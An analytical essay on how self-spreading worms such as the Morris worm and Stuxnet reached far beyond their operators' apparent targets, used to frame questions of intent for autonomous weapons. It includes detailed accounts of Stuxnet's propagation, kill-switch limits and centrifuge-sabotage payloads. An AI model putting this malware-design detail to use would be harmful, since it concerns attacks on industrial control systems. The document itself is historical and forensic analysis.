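# Self-propagating malware as a precedent for unintended effects of autonomous weapons

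## How can code do what its operators did not intend?

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without a person directing each step. Whoever releases a worm chooses where it starts and writes the rules for how it spreads, but does not pick each machine it reaches. Three worms of the past two decades, Stuxnet, WannaCry and NotPetya, reached far more computers than their operators appear to have aimed at. Investigators found it harder to work out what those operators had meant each worm to do than to work out who had built and released it. The same question of intent now arises with autonomous weapons, which pick their own targets after a person switches them on.

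### The parts of a worm

*The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) defines a worm as a program that can run on its own and can pass a fully working version of itself to other machines. A virus attaches itself to another program and runs only when that program runs. The name "worm" comes from "tapeworm", by way of a 1975 science fiction novel by John Brunner. The first worms were benign. Researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto laboratory built them to do useful work across a network. *The Computer Jam* (Markoff, 1988), a newspaper account, describes some that carried messages and others that looked for broken computers. Today the word nearly always means malware, which is software that acts against the interests of the computer's owner. Spafford wanted to name such programs by how they spread, because intent and effect are sometimes hard to judge.

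Every worm needs a propagation routine, which finds and infects further computers. Many also carry a payload, which does the damage, for instance by erasing files. Szor, in a textbook chapter on worms, counts the first as essential and the second as optional. A worm reaches its first victims through its initial infection vector, such as a USB stick that someone carries into a building or an update to a program the victims already trust. It may spread by a different route afterwards.

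A worm's propagation routine and payload can have different targets because each can use its own test to select them. *A Taxonomy of Computer Worms*, by Weaver, Paxson and colleagues, classifies worms separately by how they find targets and by what payload they carry. A hypothetical worm might copy itself onto any office computer with a certain flaw but run its payload only on computers that control one model of water pump. If ten thousand computers had the flaw and three of them controlled that pump, the worm would infect ten thousand and damage three. The owners of the other 9,997 would still have to remove it. Stuxnet worked much like this. The number of infected machines is therefore a poor guide to what the operators wanted to break.

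A worm uses up computing time and network capacity as it spreads, so it can bring machines to a halt even if it carries no payload.

### Authorship and intent

Proving who built and released a piece of code does not prove what effects they intended. A confession to writing a worm would not establish whether its author wanted a hospital on another continent to lose its records.

A person can intend the effects of a single act to different degrees. Suppose a householder puts down poison for rats. The rats' deaths are an *aimed-at effect*, a harm the person was trying to cause. The householder also knows that the neighbour's cat crosses the garden every night and eats whatever it finds, but leaves the bait in the open. The cat's death is an *accepted effect*, one the person foresaw as likely and did not prevent. Then a storm bursts an old drain, and the water carries bait into a pond two streets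 away, where it kills the fish. Their deaths are an *accidental effect*, one the person neither wanted nor foresaw as likely.

Criminal lawyers commonly use "recklessness" to mean knowing of a serious risk and running it anyway. Reckless harms are mostly accepted effects, as in the case of the cat. But a court might still find someone reckless who knew of a danger and honestly thought it improbable, even though the harm would be accidental under the definition above. Harm is also accidental under that definition when someone never thought of a danger that any careful person would have seen, which lawyers call negligence, so a person can be at fault for an accidental effect.

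### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student in computer science at Cornell University, released a worm onto the internet, which then linked some 60,000 computers, many of them at universities and military sites. It is the first clear case with a known author and a disputed intent. The worm had no payload. According to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit's ruling on his criminal appeal, Morris wanted to show how weak the network's security was. He meant the worm to spread widely while using too little computing time to be noticed. He released it from a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to hide its origin at Cornell.

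Morris knew that several copies on one computer would slow it down and eventually crash it, so he made the worm check each computer for an existing copy before installing a new one. An administrator could have blocked the worm by making a clean computer report that it already had a copy, so Morris made the worm install itself anyway one time in seven. He also counted on people shutting their computers down every week or two, which would clear out accumulated copies. But he underestimated how often the worm would reach computers that already had it.

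An entry in Spafford's chronology gives an idea of the size of the error. One computer in the physics department at the University of Chicago logged more than 225 infection attempts from machines at Cornell between midnight and 7:30 in the morning. If 225 attempts had each reached the check on a computer that already had the worm, a rate of one in seven would have added about 32 copies. At one in 1,000, which Markoff suggested would have been low enough to escape detection, the expected number is about 0.2, so most likely none. Each extra copy also sent out attempts of its own. (Markoff, writing within a week of the release, gave the actual rate as one in ten. Spafford, who studied the decompiled code, agrees with the court on one in seven, but on his reading one copy in seven skipped the check for other copies altogether.)

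Other faults let more copies accumulate. Spafford found that when two copies met on one machine, the one due to quit spent a long time guessing passwords before it did so, and that on heavily loaded computers the check for other copies could fail. Orman (2003) points out in *The Morris Worm* that the worm therefore became less able to limit itself as infections rose, and a hundred or more copies could be running on a single machine. Morris had no way to follow the worm's progress or call it back.

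Princeton's main computer crashed shortly after midnight. By then Morris had seen that the worm was spreading much faster than he expected. He contacted a friend at Harvard, who posted an anonymous warning at 3:34 a.m. with brief instructions for stopping the worm. The network was so clogged that the warning took more than a day to get through.

Nobody knows exactly how many computers the worm infected. GAO's *Computer Security* (1989), a review by the auditors of the US Congress, put the number at up to 6,000 and found lost computing and staff time but no permanent damage. A commission appointed by Cornell could not confirm the 6,000 and would say only that the number was "surely in the thousands", according to a university newspaper article that comer reposted to a newsgroup (*a nice summary of the Cornell report*, 1989). Spafford estimated that the worm infected under 5 percent of the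 network, which would mean fewer than about 3,000 computers. Dealing with the worm cost $200 at some sites and more than $53,000 at others.

After three days, on the morning of 5 November, the *New York Times* named Morris as the worm's author. Spafford had little evidence of motive beyond the decompiled code, and he drew two modest conclusions from it. The worm contained no instructions to damage anything, although such a skilled programmer could easily have added some, so he thought immediate destruction was probably not the aim. It also contained nothing to halt its spread and took a complicated command to start, so he thought it unlikely that the author had started it by accident or had wanted it to stay small. He refused to conclude more than that. He objected to people who called the worm a harmless experiment or a prank, because they were inferring a motive from the program's behaviour,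 and he allowed that the author might have meant to clog the network.

Morris's friends blamed a programming error. The Los Angeles Times' *Legal Doubts Rise in Computer Virus Case* reported that his father, a senior government computer security scientist, said everything he had heard pointed to no intent of damage. Neither his friends nor his father were neutral, but the Cornell commission reached a similar view without interviewing Morris, who declined on his lawyer's advice. It concluded that he probably did not intend to destroy data and probably did intend the worm to spread widely, and it found no evidence that he wanted it to replicate uncontrollably. But it also accused him of "reckless disregard" of the probable consequences. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Cornell Report Reviews Morris Computer Virus*, the commission held that he clearly should have known the worm would replicate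 out of control.

A finding that Morris "should have known" his worm would jam computers is weaker than a finding that he "knew", and only the second would make the jam an accepted effect rather than an accidental one. The worm's check for existing copies shows that he understood how it could crash a computer, but also that he took a step to prevent that. He got a number wrong at a time when, as Orman notes, no one had any idea how fast a worm could spread between internet systems. The jam looks accidental but careless, since he released a worm he could not stop onto a national network.

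### United States v. Morris

Some lawyers doubted early on that any of this would help him. The Harvard Crimson's *`Virus' Inquiry Hears Vital Harvard Testimony* (1988) quotes a Florida prosecutor who thought that someone who intended only to enter a system might still be responsible for the resulting damage. He said the fact that the worm grew beyond expectations "does not necessarily negate his guilt".

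A federal jury convicted Morris under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. The provision applied to anyone who "intentionally accesses" certain computers without authorization and thereby damages information or prevents its authorized use, causing a loss of $1,000 or more. Morris argued on appeal that "intentionally" applied to both the access and the harm, so the government had to prove he meant to shut people out of their computers as well as to get into them.

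In Morris's case, the government argued partly that a comma separated the damage clause from the adverb "intentionally". The judges did not think the comma settled the matter and turned to the history of the text. In the 1984 version of the offence, Congress had written "knowingly" twice, once for the entry and once for the harm. In 1986 it wrote "intentionally" only once, beside "accesses". Its stated concern was for people who enter someone else's files by mistake, which relates to entry rather than damage. Some of the history supported Morris. The Senate report referred to penalizing those who "intentionally alter, damage, or destroy" data, and the House committee had called the offence "malicious damage". The judges treated this as isolated language and upheld the conviction in 1991, holding that the government had to prove intent to gain access but not intent to cause damage.

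Morris also argued that he had merely exceeded the access he already had as a legitimate user of computers at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley. The propagation routine counted against him because he had designed it to enter computers where he had no account. His sentence was three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a $10,050 fine. Kerr (2018) cites a similar later ruling, *United States v. Sablan* (1996), in which the Ninth Circuit rejected the argument that the 1994 version of the provision required intent to cause damage.

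The conviction therefore did not depend on whether Morris had foreseen that his worm would jam computers. Prosecutors only had to prove that he wrote the worm and deliberately entered the computers.

### Three later worms, and autonomous weapons

Governments deciding how to respond to an attack, and insurers deciding whether to pay for the damage, could not always set the rest aside in that way. Three worms raised the question for them.

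| Worm | Date | State blamed | Apparent target | Extent of spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | Discovered June 2010 | United States and Israel, in press accounts; neither has acknowledged it | Uranium centrifuges at Natanz, Iran | About 100,000 computers by September 2010, most of them in Iran |
| WannaCry | May 2017 | North Korea | No particular victim; infected machines displayed a ransom demand | More than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries |
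| NotPetya | June 2017 | Russia | Organisations in Ukraine | Ukraine and more than 60 other countries |

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human decision. Leys uses nearly the same definition in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense*. Leys notes that scholars dispute the wording almost as intensely as the weapons' legality, but their definitions all include independence in selecting and engaging targets. For example, the Israeli Harpy drone searches for enemy radars by their emissions after launch and dives into the one it finds. The remotely piloted Predator is physically similar, but it is not autonomous by this definition because a person chooses its targets.

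A drone does not copy itself, but people compare autonomous weapons with worms because the operators of both set rules in advance, which a program then applies to targets that no person has examined. If the program hits something unexpected, proof of who released it may not show what they intended, as with a worm.

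## How did Stuxnet reach computers around the world?

Stuxnet's operators built it to damage uranium centrifuges at Natanz, an Iranian enrichment plant. The plant's control computers had no connection to the internet, so the code had to get in with the people who worked on them. Engineers program the industrial controllers in such a plant with Step 7, a Windows program from the German company Siemens. They often do this from a laptop plugged into the controller, and they carry project files on USB sticks.

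### From project files to USB sticks and networks

The earliest recovered version, numbered 0.5 in its own code, spread only through Step 7 project files. *Stuxnet 0.5*, by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, explains that the worm wrote itself into any project on a USB stick plugged into an infected computer. It also wrote itself into projects on the computer's own disk, which an engineer might then email to a colleague. The operators registered its control servers in 2005, and someone uploaded a copy to a public malware-scanning service in November 2007.

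Stuxnet version 0.5 could infect only computers that had the Siemens software needed to open an infected project, so it spread mostly among control engineers, in Iran and elsewhere. Symantec, the American security company that published the analysis, was still finding a few dormant copies in project files around the world long after the version's stop date.

Researchers have recovered three later versions, and all of them could spread much more easily.

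| Version | Date | Ways of spreading | Built-in stop date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | In circulation by November 2007 | Step 7 project files | 4 July 2009 |
| 1.001 | Compiled 22 June 2009 | Project files, USB sticks, local networks | 24 June 2012 |
| 1.100 | Compiled 1 March 2010 | As in 2009, but merely viewing the contents of a USB stick could now start an infection | 24 June 2012 |
| 1.101 | Compiled 14 April 2010 | As in March 2010 | 24 June 2012 |

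From June 2009 the worm could infect Windows computers whether or not they had Step 7, and could move between computers on the same local network. Copies on the same network also compared version numbers, and the newer version replaced the older one, so an update could reach a computer without internet access.

In *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013), Ralph Langner, a specialist in the security of industrial control systems, suggests why the attackers made a weapon that depended on secrecy spread by itself. He thinks they had lost the ability to infect the computers of people authorised to enter the plant. Alternatively, outside firms they could not reach directly may have installed the equipment they now wanted to attack. In either case, the worm would have had to spread to the plant from computers further away. He adds that a self-spreading worm might also help the attackers discover secret nuclear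 sites.

This is an inference from the code, and other analysts drew a slightly different one. Roel Schouwenberg of the Russian security company Kaspersky told Computerworld in 2010 that the 2009 version had probably failed to reach its target, so the attackers took the risk of releasing a more aggressive one. Liam O Murchu of Symantec thought that possible but said the code contained no clear clues.

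Dutch journalists have named a person who may have provided the earlier access. In 2019 the newspaper *de Volkskrant* reported that an Iranian engineer recruited by the Dutch intelligence service AIVD had carried the worm into Natanz on a USB stick around September 2007. NL Times' *Netherlands played crucial role in sabotaging Iran's nuclear program* (2019) summarises that account. In January 2024 *de Volkskrant* instead identified the man as Erik van Sabben, a Dutch engineer living in Dubai who did business in Iran and had an Iranian wife. The newspaper had interviewed dozens of people, 19 of them from the Dutch intelligence services, according to DutchNews.nl's *Dutch engineer carried out Iranian nuclear sabotage* (2024).

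The delivery method is the weakest part of the newer account. One source told the newspaper that the worm came in on a water pump that van Sabben installed. SecurityWeek's *Dutch Engineer Used Water Pump to Get Billion-Dollar Stuxnet Malware* quotes Langner's reply that "a water pump cannot carry a copy of Stuxnet". Michael Hayden, who headed the CIA at the time, could not confirm that a pump was used because the matter was still classified. Wouter Scherpenisse, a cybersecurity researcher quoted in Erasmus School of Law's *The Stuxnet Operation*, said that nobody can be certain that the AIVD took an active part, and that van Sabben may not have known what he was carrying.

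Both versions of the story date the delivery to 2007, which fits the copy uploaded that November. A person plausibly brought version 0.5 into the plant, but who did it and how remain unsettled. Sources also disagree about when van Sabben died. DutchNews.nl says he died two years after the 2007 sabotage, which would be about when the self-spreading version appeared and would fit Langner's guess about lost access. SecurityWeek says he died two weeks after the attack.

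### The count and the log

VirusBlokAda, an antivirus company in Belarus, reported the worm on 17 June 2010. About a month later, Symantec began monitoring traffic from infected computers to the attackers' two control servers. By 29 September it had counted about 100,000 infected computers, with internet addresses in more than 155 countries. About 60 percent of the computers were in Iran, and the other 40,000 or so averaged fewer than 300 per country.

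The true total was probably higher. Symantec could not count infected computers that were unable to contact the servers, including any in an isolated plant. Reports of new infections from Iran also stopped on 22 August, most likely because Iran had blocked connections to the servers.

Symantec traced where the infections began by using a log stored inside the worm. Each time Stuxnet infected a computer, it added the time and the names of the computer and its network domain to the log, and the next copy carried the whole log with it. A single sample could therefore document a chain of infections, for example from a laptop in Isfahan to a factory server, then to a supplier's office, and finally to the computer in Minsk where the sample was found. From 3,280 samples, Symantec reconstructed about 12,000 infections and traced all of them back to ten initial infections at five organisations, each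 with a presence in Iran.

Symantec withheld the names of the five companies, but Kaspersky identified them in *Stuxnet* (2014), using more than 2,000 samples of its own. Four were industrial automation companies: Foolad Technic, Behpajooh, Neda and Control Gostar Jahed. The fifth was probably Kalaye Electric, which had developed Iran's centrifuges. Some of the companies were infected more than once. All three later versions infected Behpajooh's computers, one after another. On 11 May 2010, a single USB stick infected three computers at the fifth company.

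Most of the spread came from one of the first ten infections. On 23 March 2010, the March version of Stuxnet infected a computer, probably a laptop, at Behpajooh. That version accounts for 69 percent of the infections in the log. A month later it spread from Behpajooh's network to one that Kaspersky believes belonged to Mobarakeh Steel, Iran's largest steelmaker, which did business with dozens of other companies. By July this chain of infections had reached companies in Russia and Belarus.

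The attackers infected Behpajooh again in May with an almost identical version, but it hardly spread. Symantec suggested that the March copy may have landed in a department with looser security, but warned that the difference might only reflect the small number of samples it had recovered. The log covers only about an eighth of the infections Symantec counted. If the difference is real, the size of the outbreak depended a good deal on which computer was infected first.

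### Did it escape from Natanz?

In the best-known account, Stuxnet spread outwards from the Natanz plant. *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran*, a *New York Times* article (Sanger, 2012), based this account on interviews with American, European and Israeli officials who would not be named. According to the officials, the attackers sent a new variant into Natanz in the summer of 2010, and a programming error let it spread to an engineer's computer that was connected to the centrifuges. When the engineer left the plant and connected the computer to the internet, the worm did not detect that its surroundings had changed and began copying itself around the world. One official told President Obama, "We think there was a modification done by the Israelis".

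Sanger repeated the story that month in a radio interview, published as Michigan Public's *'Obama's Secret Wars' Against America's Threats* (2012). He said he and his colleagues "had it backward" when they first supposed that intelligence officers had released Stuxnet outside the plant in the hope that it would get in.

The log suggests that their first idea was closer to the truth. *Stuxnet infected Natanz plant via carefully selected targets* (Grooten, 2014) reports that O Murchu concluded from the log that all the infections began outside Natanz. This alone does not rule out an escape from the plant, because a chain of infections could start at a contractor, pass into the plant and come out again on a laptop. But Kaspersky traced the largest branch step by step and found that it went next from Behpajooh to the steelworks.

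Langner's objection is about what the worm could physically do. An infected controller held only the payload. The propagation routine stayed behind on the Windows computers, so a laptop plugged into the controller had nothing to catch. Larry Constantine, who had helped to design some of Siemens's Step 7 tools, had made the same point in an interview that Schneier (2012), in *Another Stuxnet Post*, quoted on his security blog. A reader there replied that Sanger might only have been using loose language, and that the laptop could have caught the worm from another Windows computer on the plant's network. Constantine answered that engineers in a secure plant disconnect a computer from everything else before attaching it to a controller, though he allowed that he might have some details wrong. (He did go too far in claiming that Stuxnet was never widespread, which is hard to square with 100,000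 infections.)

Stuxnet spread only between computers that shared a local network or exchanged files on USB sticks. Unlike Morris's worm, which searched for other machines across a national network, it never tried to connect to random internet addresses. It therefore did not spread across the internet in the way Sanger described.

Stuxnet reached computers in 155 countries, and Langner attributes this spread to contractors. In his account, a contractor takes an infected laptop from Natanz to another client, such as a cement plant, and connects it to the network there. Other contractors at the plant pick up the worm and carry it to their own clients. Eventually someone connects to a distant office over a virtual private network, which links computers in different places as if they were on the same local network. The worm can then spread between them even if they are a continent apart. Symantec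 likewise attributed the spread beyond the first five organisations to those organisations' work with partners.

On Langner's account, an engineer's laptop may well have carried Stuxnet out of Natanz at some point. This would not have required a programming error, because the propagation routine would have been working as designed. The White House meeting Sanger describes may also have happened much as he reports it. His sources could have been repeating a mistaken technical explanation that someone gave the president.

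### Limits on the spread

The attackers tried to contain the worm. A copy on a USB stick deleted itself after infecting three computers, and the worm copied itself to new sticks only during the first 21 days of an infection. It was also set to stop infecting computers after 24 June 2012. An end date like this is a simple kill switch, a condition built into malware that makes it stop spreading or running. Kaspersky's *The Day The Stuxnet Died* notes that one of the network routes was due to close a year earlier, on 1 June 2011. It takes the dates as a sign that the attackers expected to update the worm by June 2011 and to retire or replace it by June 2012.

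O Murchu told Computerworld in 2010 that the limits made it "clear that the attackers did not want Stuxnet to spread very far."

The limit of three applied to each USB stick, so it did not cap the worm's total spread. Every newly infected computer could put a fresh copy on the next stick plugged into it. If each infected computer passed the worm to three more, the tenth round alone would add 59,049 infections. Copies that spread over a local network did not count towards the limit.

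### Side effect or accepted cost?

Symantec's dossier calls the infections beyond the initial targets "unintentional side-effects" of the way the worm spread. Kaspersky blames "certain errors or design flaws" that made the attackers lose control. Langner concludes from much the same facts that the attackers clearly expected and accepted the spread to uninvolved computers, and were keen to watch it.

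Langner's main evidence is that infected computers that could reach the control servers reported their names, their internet addresses and whether they had the Siemens software. He thinks the attackers would have learned from these reports about the contractors who worked at Natanz, their other clients and perhaps hidden nuclear facilities.

The reports are good evidence that the attackers expected to infect computers they had not picked out, but they don't reliably show how many. Even attackers who expected only a few hundred infections among Iranian engineering firms would have wanted the same information, if only to learn whether the worm was getting closer to the plant.

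The two readings also overlap, because "unintentional" can describe an effect the attackers accepted as well as an accident. Symantec writes in the same dossier that the attackers may have considered the collateral damage "a necessity" for reaching their target. The limits on spread are consistent with an accepted side effect, since attackers who foresaw it and disliked it may well have tried to keep it small.

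Langner's reading is the stronger one, at least for infections close to the source, because of how the worm reached Natanz. The attackers chose companies because their staff carried computers and files between clients, and a worm that such people can carry to one client will probably reach the others. The attackers therefore seem to have accepted infections at those other clients. It is much less certain that they foresaw tens of thousands of infections outside Iran. Nearly identical code had hardly spread from most of the other places where they released it, and if Sanger's sources are right, the news surprised the White House.

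According to Sanger, Obama asked at that meeting, "Should we shut this thing down?", and then decided to continue. Langner argues that the attackers could not have called the attack off, because Stuxnet contained nothing that would remove the payload from an infected controller. Only the engineers at the plant could do that, by reloading the controllers from clean computers. At most, the attackers could have stopped sending in new attack code.

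The attackers had little control over Stuxnet once it was released because of the target they chose. McDonald and colleagues note that even version 0.5 had to work on its own, because its operators could not reach the target network over the internet. The attackers had limited online control over the later versions, but this ended in August 2010, when Iran's national telecommunications provider cut off traffic to the control servers. Computer owners could still remove the worm, and Microsoft was patching the flaws it used, but the attackers could do little more than wait for its end date, almost two years away.

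## How did analysts work out what Stuxnet was built to hit?

The first people to write about Stuxnet thought it was a spying tool. Symantec's *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2010), a blog post introducing the company's longer analysis, mentions early descriptions of a program that stole design data from industrial control systems. On 15 July 2010, Ralph Langner read one such story, about a worm that used a preset password to get into the database of a Siemens plant-monitoring program. In *Stuxnet und die Folgen* (2017), he recalls thinking that industrial spies do not work like that and setting the matter aside.

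### From spying to sabotage

On 6 August Symantec reported that Stuxnet could put its own code on industrial controllers, the small computers that run motors and valves, and hide it there. The company also listed the functions of Siemens's software that the worm intercepted. Langner noticed that a spy who wanted to read plant data would have no use for many of these functions, which engineers use to load new programs onto a controller.

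Later that month he and two colleagues, Andreas Timm and Ralf Rosen, released the worm in their laboratory with a few Siemens controllers as bait. They knew of many ways in which malware could crash or stall a controller, and Stuxnet tried none of them. It examined each controller and then left it alone. When they offered it a controller with an empty memory, it still tried to read one particular block of data. Langner concluded that the worm was looking for one specific program in one specific plant. (The block may have been a weaker clue than he thought, because Symantec's later analysis appears to treat it as one of Stuxnet's own. But the worm had also ignored every ordinary controller, which pointed the same way.)

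On 27 August Langner told a conference organiser by email that the evidence pointed to sabotage, and mentioned a theory that Iran's nuclear programme was the target. His team then made a bait controller look like one Stuxnet was built to attack, and watched Stuxnet load hostile code onto it. On 16 September he published part of that code and the theory.

Langner's case that the target was Iran's nuclear programme was still loose. The antivirus company Sophos had found far more infections in Iran than in any other country. He reasoned that anyone who wrote such complex malware to hit a single plant must have thought the plant very important. He could think of no highly automated industry in Iran, but he knew that plans already existed for a military strike on its nuclear sites.

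### Bushehr or Natanz?

Most of the computers that Stuxnet infected were in Iran, but analysts could not identify its target from the locations of the infections. The payload might have been meant for any single one of the infected computers.

Even the names of the first companies infected, which came out later, would not have narrowed the target to one industry. Zetter describes two of these companies in *An Unprecedented Look at Stuxnet, the World's First Digital Weapon*. Behpajooh had installed Siemens controllers at a steel plant in Isfahan, with the same kind of network modules that Stuxnet looked for. Neda had fitted Siemens controllers to gas pipelines. Iran therefore had more automated industry than Langner acknowledged, and a saboteur might have wanted to hit any of it. As late as February 2011, Symantec still described the likely target as an Iranian facility "such as a gas pipeline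 or power plant".

The geographic spread of infections even pointed to the wrong nuclear site. The early favourite was Bushehr, a power reactor that a Russian contractor was building for Iran. Arms Control Wonk's *The Mystery of Stuxnet* (2010) reported infections in China, Indonesia, India and Pakistan as well. A post on Schneier on Security says the same contractor was active in Indonesia, India and Pakistan, and describes how the Bushehr rumour lost its caveats as it passed from the computer press to the general press. Schneier on Security's *The Stuxnet Worm* (2010) had already noted on 22 September that there was little evidence for the rumour.

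Once people had a theory, they found clues that fit it. The worm contained the word "myrtus", which the programmers may have left in by accident. Myrtus means myrtle, which in Hebrew is Hadassah, another name for Queen Esther, who saved the Jews of Persia. Schneier replied that, by the same reasoning, druids might have written Stuxnet. In any case, the clue concerned who wrote the worm and would not have helped anyone decide whether its target was Bushehr or Natanz.

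Frank Rieger, chief technology officer of the Berlin security firm GSMK, argued that autumn that the target was Natanz. His main reason, according to Eurasia Review's *German Cyber-Security Expert*, was that Natanz enriched uranium and so posed a greater weapons risk than a power reactor. Rieger also pointed to events in 2009, including falling output at Natanz, a rumoured accident there and the sudden resignation of the head of Iran's atomic energy agency. He had the right plant, but his dates were unreliable. Eurasia Review says the worm began spreading in January 2009, whereas Foreign Policy Blogs (2010) gives that month as its termination date. Neither account matches the release or stop date of any version that researchers have since recovered.

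### The conditions for an attack

The payload provided firmer evidence because it checked several conditions before acting, and analysts could infer the target from these conditions. Investigators might one day do the same with targeting code recovered from a drone.

Stuxnet carried two payloads for two models of Siemens controller. Only the payload for the smaller model, the S7-315, worked in the 2009 and 2010 versions. By November 2010, Symantec had established that this payload interfered with frequency converters, which set the speed of an electric motor by changing the frequency of its current.

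| Checked by the payload | Condition | Natanz |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | Siemens S7-315 with a particular network module | Iran had obtained this general type of controller in 2002 or 2003 |
| Frequency converters | At least 33 made by Vacon of Finland or Fararo Paya of Tehran | Makes unknown to outside inspectors |
| Operating range | 807 to 1,210 Hz, observed for about 13 days | Nominally 1,064 Hz; often 1,007 Hz in practice |

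A centrifuge is a tube that spins uranium gas at high speed to separate its lighter atoms from its heavier ones. Iran's standard model, the IR-1, normally turns at 63,000 revolutions per minute, according to the 2004 confession of the Pakistani nuclear smuggler A. Q. Khan. Its motor turns once for each cycle of the current, so dividing by 60 gives a frequency of 1,050 Hz, near the middle of the range in the table. During an attack the payload raised the maximum to 1,410 Hz, or 84,600 revolutions per minute, about a third above normal.

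On 22 December 2010 the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group that tracks nuclear programmes, compared these numbers with what it knew of the plant. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) reports two close matches. The first was 1,064 Hz, the frequency to which the payload returned the motors after slowing them. A government official had told the institute in mid-2008, two years before anyone reported Stuxnet, that this was the IR-1's nominal frequency. The second was the 1,410 Hz maximum. At that frequency the wall of an IR-1 rotor would move at 443 metres per second, and the aluminium breaks at roughly 440 to 450.

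Albright and colleagues could not confirm which makes of converter Natanz used. Iran had never told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects nuclear sites, and it had also bought some converters from German and Turkish firms. If Natanz was the target, the attackers had information about its equipment that the inspectors lacked.

The number of converters the payload could handle also fits Natanz. Symantec found that the payload supported up to six network modules with 31 converters each, although Siemens recommended no more than four modules for that controller. Centrifuges at Natanz were piped together in cascades of 164 to enrich uranium in steps, and according to Langner, each centrifuge had its own drive. Five modules would have served only 155 centrifuges, so a cascade needed six.

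### The leftover code

Stuxnet's other payload, written for the more powerful S7-417 controller, was much more complex. In the later versions it never ran because one function was missing. Symantec thought it looked unfinished and at first did not publish what it was supposed to do.

In the autumn of 2010 Langner thought the S7-417 might control valves and pumps for the same centrifuges, but he considered it more likely that its payload had a different target, because the two payloads looked like the work of different people using different tools. His candidate was the 1,000-megawatt steam turbine at Bushehr, which was wrong, though he had reasoned carefully. Siemens was a major shareholder in the turbine's Russian manufacturer, and the plans for a nuclear plant at Belene in Bulgaria paired the same type of turbine with Siemens controllers. Langner said that details of the turbine's protection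 system, or of how a centrifuge cascade was set up, would help to settle the question.

Shortly before Christmas he learned that a cascade at Natanz had 164 centrifuges. He already knew the number from the dormant payload, which worked through six groups of 164 devices. Langner's *417 data structures cascade structure reported damage* (2010) does the sum: six cascades of 164 make 984 centrifuges. Langner later found that one S7-417 at Natanz ran the valves and pressure sensors of up to six cascades. Symantec's update of February 2011 confirmed the six groups of 164. (It also confirmed many of his other findings on this payload without giving him credit, as Langner (2011) complained.)

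The dormant payload also arranged its devices like the centrifuges in a cascade, which made it less likely that the shared number was a coincidence. Engineers divide a cascade into stages, each with several centrifuges side by side, and pass the gas from one stage to the next. Iran kept the exact layout secret, but the head of its nuclear programme had let slip on television in 2006 that a cascade had 15 stages, and the physicist Alexander Glaser used this to calculate a likely layout. The payload sorted its 164 devices into 15 groups too, of 2, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 16, 20, 24, 20, 16, 12, 8 and 4.

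Langner's *Applying Aqazadeh's revelations to Stuxnet forensic analysis* (2011) compared Glaser's layout with the payload's and found that they were nearly mirror images. Even with one reversed, they did not match exactly, because the largest stage was the fifth in Glaser's layout and the sixth in the payload's.

The exact match took another year, though the evidence had been public since 2008. Iran had released press photographs of President Ahmadinejad touring the plant, and one showed a control-room screen covered in rows of green and grey dots. One evening in December 2011, Langner realised that each dot stood for a centrifuge and that faint grey marks beneath the dots separated the stages. The number of dots in each stage exactly matched the numbers in the payload. Images of the same screens from 2012 have red lines between the stages.

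The institute in Washington had reached the same conclusion from Symantec's description of the payload. In an update excerpted in Seenthis' *#stuxnet files*, it said the payload's layout was identical to an IR-1 cascade's at Natanz and called this perhaps the strongest evidence of the target. The working payload checked for a minimum number of converters and a range of speeds. Another plant with fast motors might have met both conditions, but it is hard to think of one that would also have 164 machines in those 15 groups.

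The attackers could have deleted the dormant payload without affecting the new attack, and Langner calls their failure to do so a lapse in security. McDonald and colleagues later recovered version 0.5, in which this payload worked, and confirmed that it closed valves on the centrifuges. The "unfinished" code was therefore left over from an earlier attack, which let gas into the centrifuges but not out, so that rising pressure strained the rotors. Langner agreed with most of McDonald and colleagues' analysis but thought they had mistaken some pressure-relief valves for shut-off valves.

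### Slow wear or mass destruction?

The target checks leave little doubt that the attackers meant to damage centrifuges at Natanz, but they are much weaker evidence of how many the attackers hoped to break.

The later payload raised the motors' speed towards 1,410 Hz for 15 minutes, waited about 27 days, then spent 50 minutes slowing them towards 2 Hz and bringing them back up. After another 27 days it repeated the cycle. In theory, 1,410 Hz would tear a rotor apart, but Albright and colleagues doubted that the rotors would reach that speed. At the acceleration the code set, 15 minutes would add about 317 Hz, taking a centrifuge from 1,007 to 1,324 Hz or from 1,064 to 1,381 Hz. It might still break, because rotors vibrate violently at certain speeds. The analysts concluded that the attackers had failed if they wanted to destroy every centrifuge, but might have succeeded for a while if they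 wanted to break a limited number without detection.

Langner prefers the second reading. At the end of 2010 he wrote that the attackers did not design Stuxnet for "one simultaneous big bang", and in 2013 he argued that it was a deliberately low-yield weapon, meant to shorten the life of Iran's centrifuges. His best evidence is in the code. The earlier payload closely monitored pressures and the centrifuges' condition, and on his analysis it stopped before the gas could solidify, which would have wrecked hundreds of machines at once. The later payload did not touch the plant's separate protection system, which isolated failing centrifuges and released excess pressure. The attackers could have disabled that system with a small piece of code they had already written.

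The later payload was less restrained than this suggests. Albright and colleagues report that it switched off the converters' own warnings and safety controls. Symantec found that it also suspended a controller routine that may have been meant to shut the machines down safely. Neither found anything that would stop the plant from emptying gas out of the centrifuges in an emergency, so Langner is right about the separate system.

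Langner also argues that destroying many centrifuges at once would have gained the attackers little. In the summer of 2010 Iran was running about 4,000 centrifuges and had another 5,000 in stock. Pakistan had lost 4,000 to an earthquake in 1981 and still built a bomb. He estimates that Stuxnet set Iran back by two years, and that destroying every running centrifuge at once would have delayed it no longer. In his view, slow damage had the further advantage of frustrating Iran's engineers and making them doubt their own competence.

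The stock figures are evidence, but the two-year estimate is Langner's own, and the claim about the engineers' morale is speculation because nothing in the code shows that the attackers cared about it. Langner himself mentions a simpler reason for them to go slowly. If hundreds of centrifuges had failed together, an investigation would soon have found the cause. Attackers who wanted to break as many centrifuges as possible over several years might have written much the same code. So the code makes it unlikely that they wanted sudden mass destruction, but it doesn't show that they wanted to keep the total damage small.

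### How many centrifuges did it break?

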